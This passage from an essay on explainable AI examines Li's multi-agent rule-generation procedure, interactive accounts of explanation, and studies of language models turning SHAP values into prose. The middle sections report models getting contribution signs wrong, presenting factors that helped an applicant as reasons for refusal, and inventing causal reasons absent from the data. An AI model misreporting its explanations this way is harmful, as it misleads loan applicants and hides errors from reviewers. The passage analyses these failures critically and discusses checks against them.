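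Han and colleagues' "no free lunch" theorem showed that a simple approximation must fail somewhere. Li's result adds that a modest change in who applies can expose the failure, provided a group like A exists, but it doesn't show that many explanations are better than one.

Li uses a procedure with three language-model agents. The first reads labelled examples and writes a short list of rules, such as that a high balance makes a recently joined bank customer more likely to leave. The second predicts outcomes using only those rules. The third looks at the wrong predictions and revises the instructions for writing rules. The cycle repeats until the error levels off. Each round hides a random fifth of the inputs from the first agent, and separate runs start from differently worded prompts, so the runs produce different explanations. The last step splits these explanations into single claims and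 keeps the claims that appear in more than half of the explanations.

The final list is itself a single explanation, so the theorem applies to it too. Li anticipates this objection and replies that independent explanations will seldom be wrong about the same cases. But all the runs use the same language model and data, so their mistakes may well coincide. The vote can also discard something important. If a lender's records contain three nearly interchangeable measures of income and each explanation cites only one, each measure may fall short of a majority, and income could be left out of the summary.

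According to Li's further theorems, the procedure converges and can reach every good explanation, but Li assumes much of this in order to prove it. One assumption is that the end points of the runs come arbitrarily close to every good explanation. Another is that a badly unfaithful explanation can't lead to accurate predictions. The second assumption is doubtful when inputs are correlated, since a model can predict well from monthly pay even if annual income is what matters.

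Li tested the procedure on customers leaving a bank, survival after transplants, and clicks on a Chinese live-streaming platform, and reports better predictions and explanations than competing methods in all three. In a smaller test, GPT-4o predicted invented credit scores with a typical error of 5.97 points when it had no explanation, 3.36 with one that was 10% noise, and 0.81 with the correct one. The rules evidently contain information about the outcomes, but Li leaves the question of whether people find them useful to future work.

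No user takes part in this procedure, and majority voting removes variety among the explanations that a conversation could have used. A refused applicant might need a rule that only a few of the explanations contained.

### Explanation as interaction

In the 2022 version of explanatory pragmatism, an explainer gives an audience information that helps them draw the inferences they need. Nyrup, Connelly and colleagues (2026), in *Explanatory Pragmatism 2.0*, argue for treating explanation as "interaction rather than information transfer". They draw on Activity Theory, a tradition in psychology that studies what people do by looking at their goals and the tools they use. Their three cases are feature attribution, interface design and classroom lessons about AI. They hold that an explanation's quality depends on how well it fits the participants' goals, tools and contexts, as well as on technical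 properties such as faithfulness.

The new definition mainly changes what a critic has to evaluate. Under the earlier one, a critic could ask whether a SHAP chart contains information that a particular reader can use. Now the chart is one tool in an activity, so the critic also has to look at what the reader tried to do with it and what happened when she got stuck. Including a classroom also makes teaching people to read explanations part of explaining.

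The Navigator study somewhat supports this view, since people with the same kind of chart drew much better conclusions after a conversation about it. But they also learned about the chart's limits from the conversation, and the 2022 definition can accommodate that kind of information. A written page with the same facts might have worked nearly as well, but the study did not test one.

### Errors in the telling

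A general method produces numbers, and something has to turn them into sentences. The systems in this section divide the work differently:

| Task | TalkToModel | Explanation Navigator | Li's procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpret the question | Language model | Language model | No user question |
| Choose the method | Fidelity test, or the user | Language model | None to choose |
| Produce the content | LIME, Kernel SHAP and other operations | SHAP, ICE and other tools | Language model |
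| Write the text | Fixed templates | Language model | Language model |

An explanation built from a template cannot contain an invented reason, but its wording can still mislead. In the sample exchange, TalkToModel describes BMI as "highly important" because it ranks about third of eight features. A reviewer can find and correct such a phrase once for all users, whereas each text a language model generates has to be checked separately.

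*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) measures how often language models misreport SHAP values when they turn them into prose. The two small models tested gave the right sign (whether an input helped or hurt) only 71% to 76% of the time. If errors were independent, a text citing three inputs would have all three signs right 36% to 44% of the time. Errors probably cluster in difficult cases, which would make the true share higher. The two most expensive models were the most accurate.

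In 86% of the sign errors, the text presented an input that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the unfavourable decision. On a set of German credit records, 43% of the sign errors came from three facts that sound bad but had helped the applicant according to SHAP: having no checking account, having no known savings, and having a credit history labelled "critical". In some cases, the language model seems to have relied on how such facts usually sound rather than on the numbers it was given. In others, it misrepresented the facts to fit the decision. For a third of the students in another dataset, the three largest contributions all pointed towards passing, but two of the models still described some of these contributions as risks.

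Mistakes like these make a refusal look better justified than it was. Bordt and colleagues worried that a lender might choose its settings to get that effect, but a careless choice of language model can produce it by accident. The mistakes can also harm the applicant. If she reads that her low debts counted against her, she may spend her savings on repaying them.

Good prose also makes errors harder to spot. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) cites studies in which readers preferred written explanations to tables of contributions, and concludes that a wrong narrative is worse than a wrong table. It reports that a system for explaining credit risk, which was built the way the literature recommends, fails a minimal test of faithfulness. The paper recommends verifying the text in a separate step before anyone reads it.

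*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) proposes such a step. One agent extracts each input's rank, sign and value from the finished text, compares them with the SHAP table and lists any mismatches. Another agent turns the list into corrections for the writer. This should catch the sign errors if the first agent reads the text correctly.

The check would not catch every invented reason. Suppose the text comparing our applicant with her colleague reads: "Your debts of 15,000 lowered your score most, because people with heavy debts tend to miss payments." The rank, sign and value are all correct. But the part after "because" appears nowhere in the SHAP table, and the lender's formula contains a weight for debt but no reason for it. The language model supplied that reason, which may be true of borrowers in general. A stricter check would have to flag every claim with no counterpart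 in the table, including advice about what to change, which SHAP values alone can't support.

### A second model in the system

TalkToModel and the Explanation Navigator still treat the explained model as a black box, and in that sense both remain model-agnostic.

They are less general in other ways. TalkToModel handles only tabular data and needs new training examples for each dataset. The Navigator's notes have to suit the model as well as the method. According to one note, a SHAP chart does not show what happens if an applicant changes an input. This is right for a neural network, but it is too strict for the first lender if the applicant knows that the lender uses a weighted sum and can work out the weights from her contributions.

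In Li's procedure, the language model that writes the rules also makes the predictions, so the procedure is closer to what Sokol and Flach call ante-hoc explanation. To explain a lender's existing model this way, someone would have to replace the real outcomes in the examples with that model's decisions.

When a language model writes the text of an explanation, the explanation depends on that model as well as the one being explained. A lender that switched to a cheaper language model could start giving applicants false reasons, even if its scoring model, comparison data and SHAP values stayed the same.
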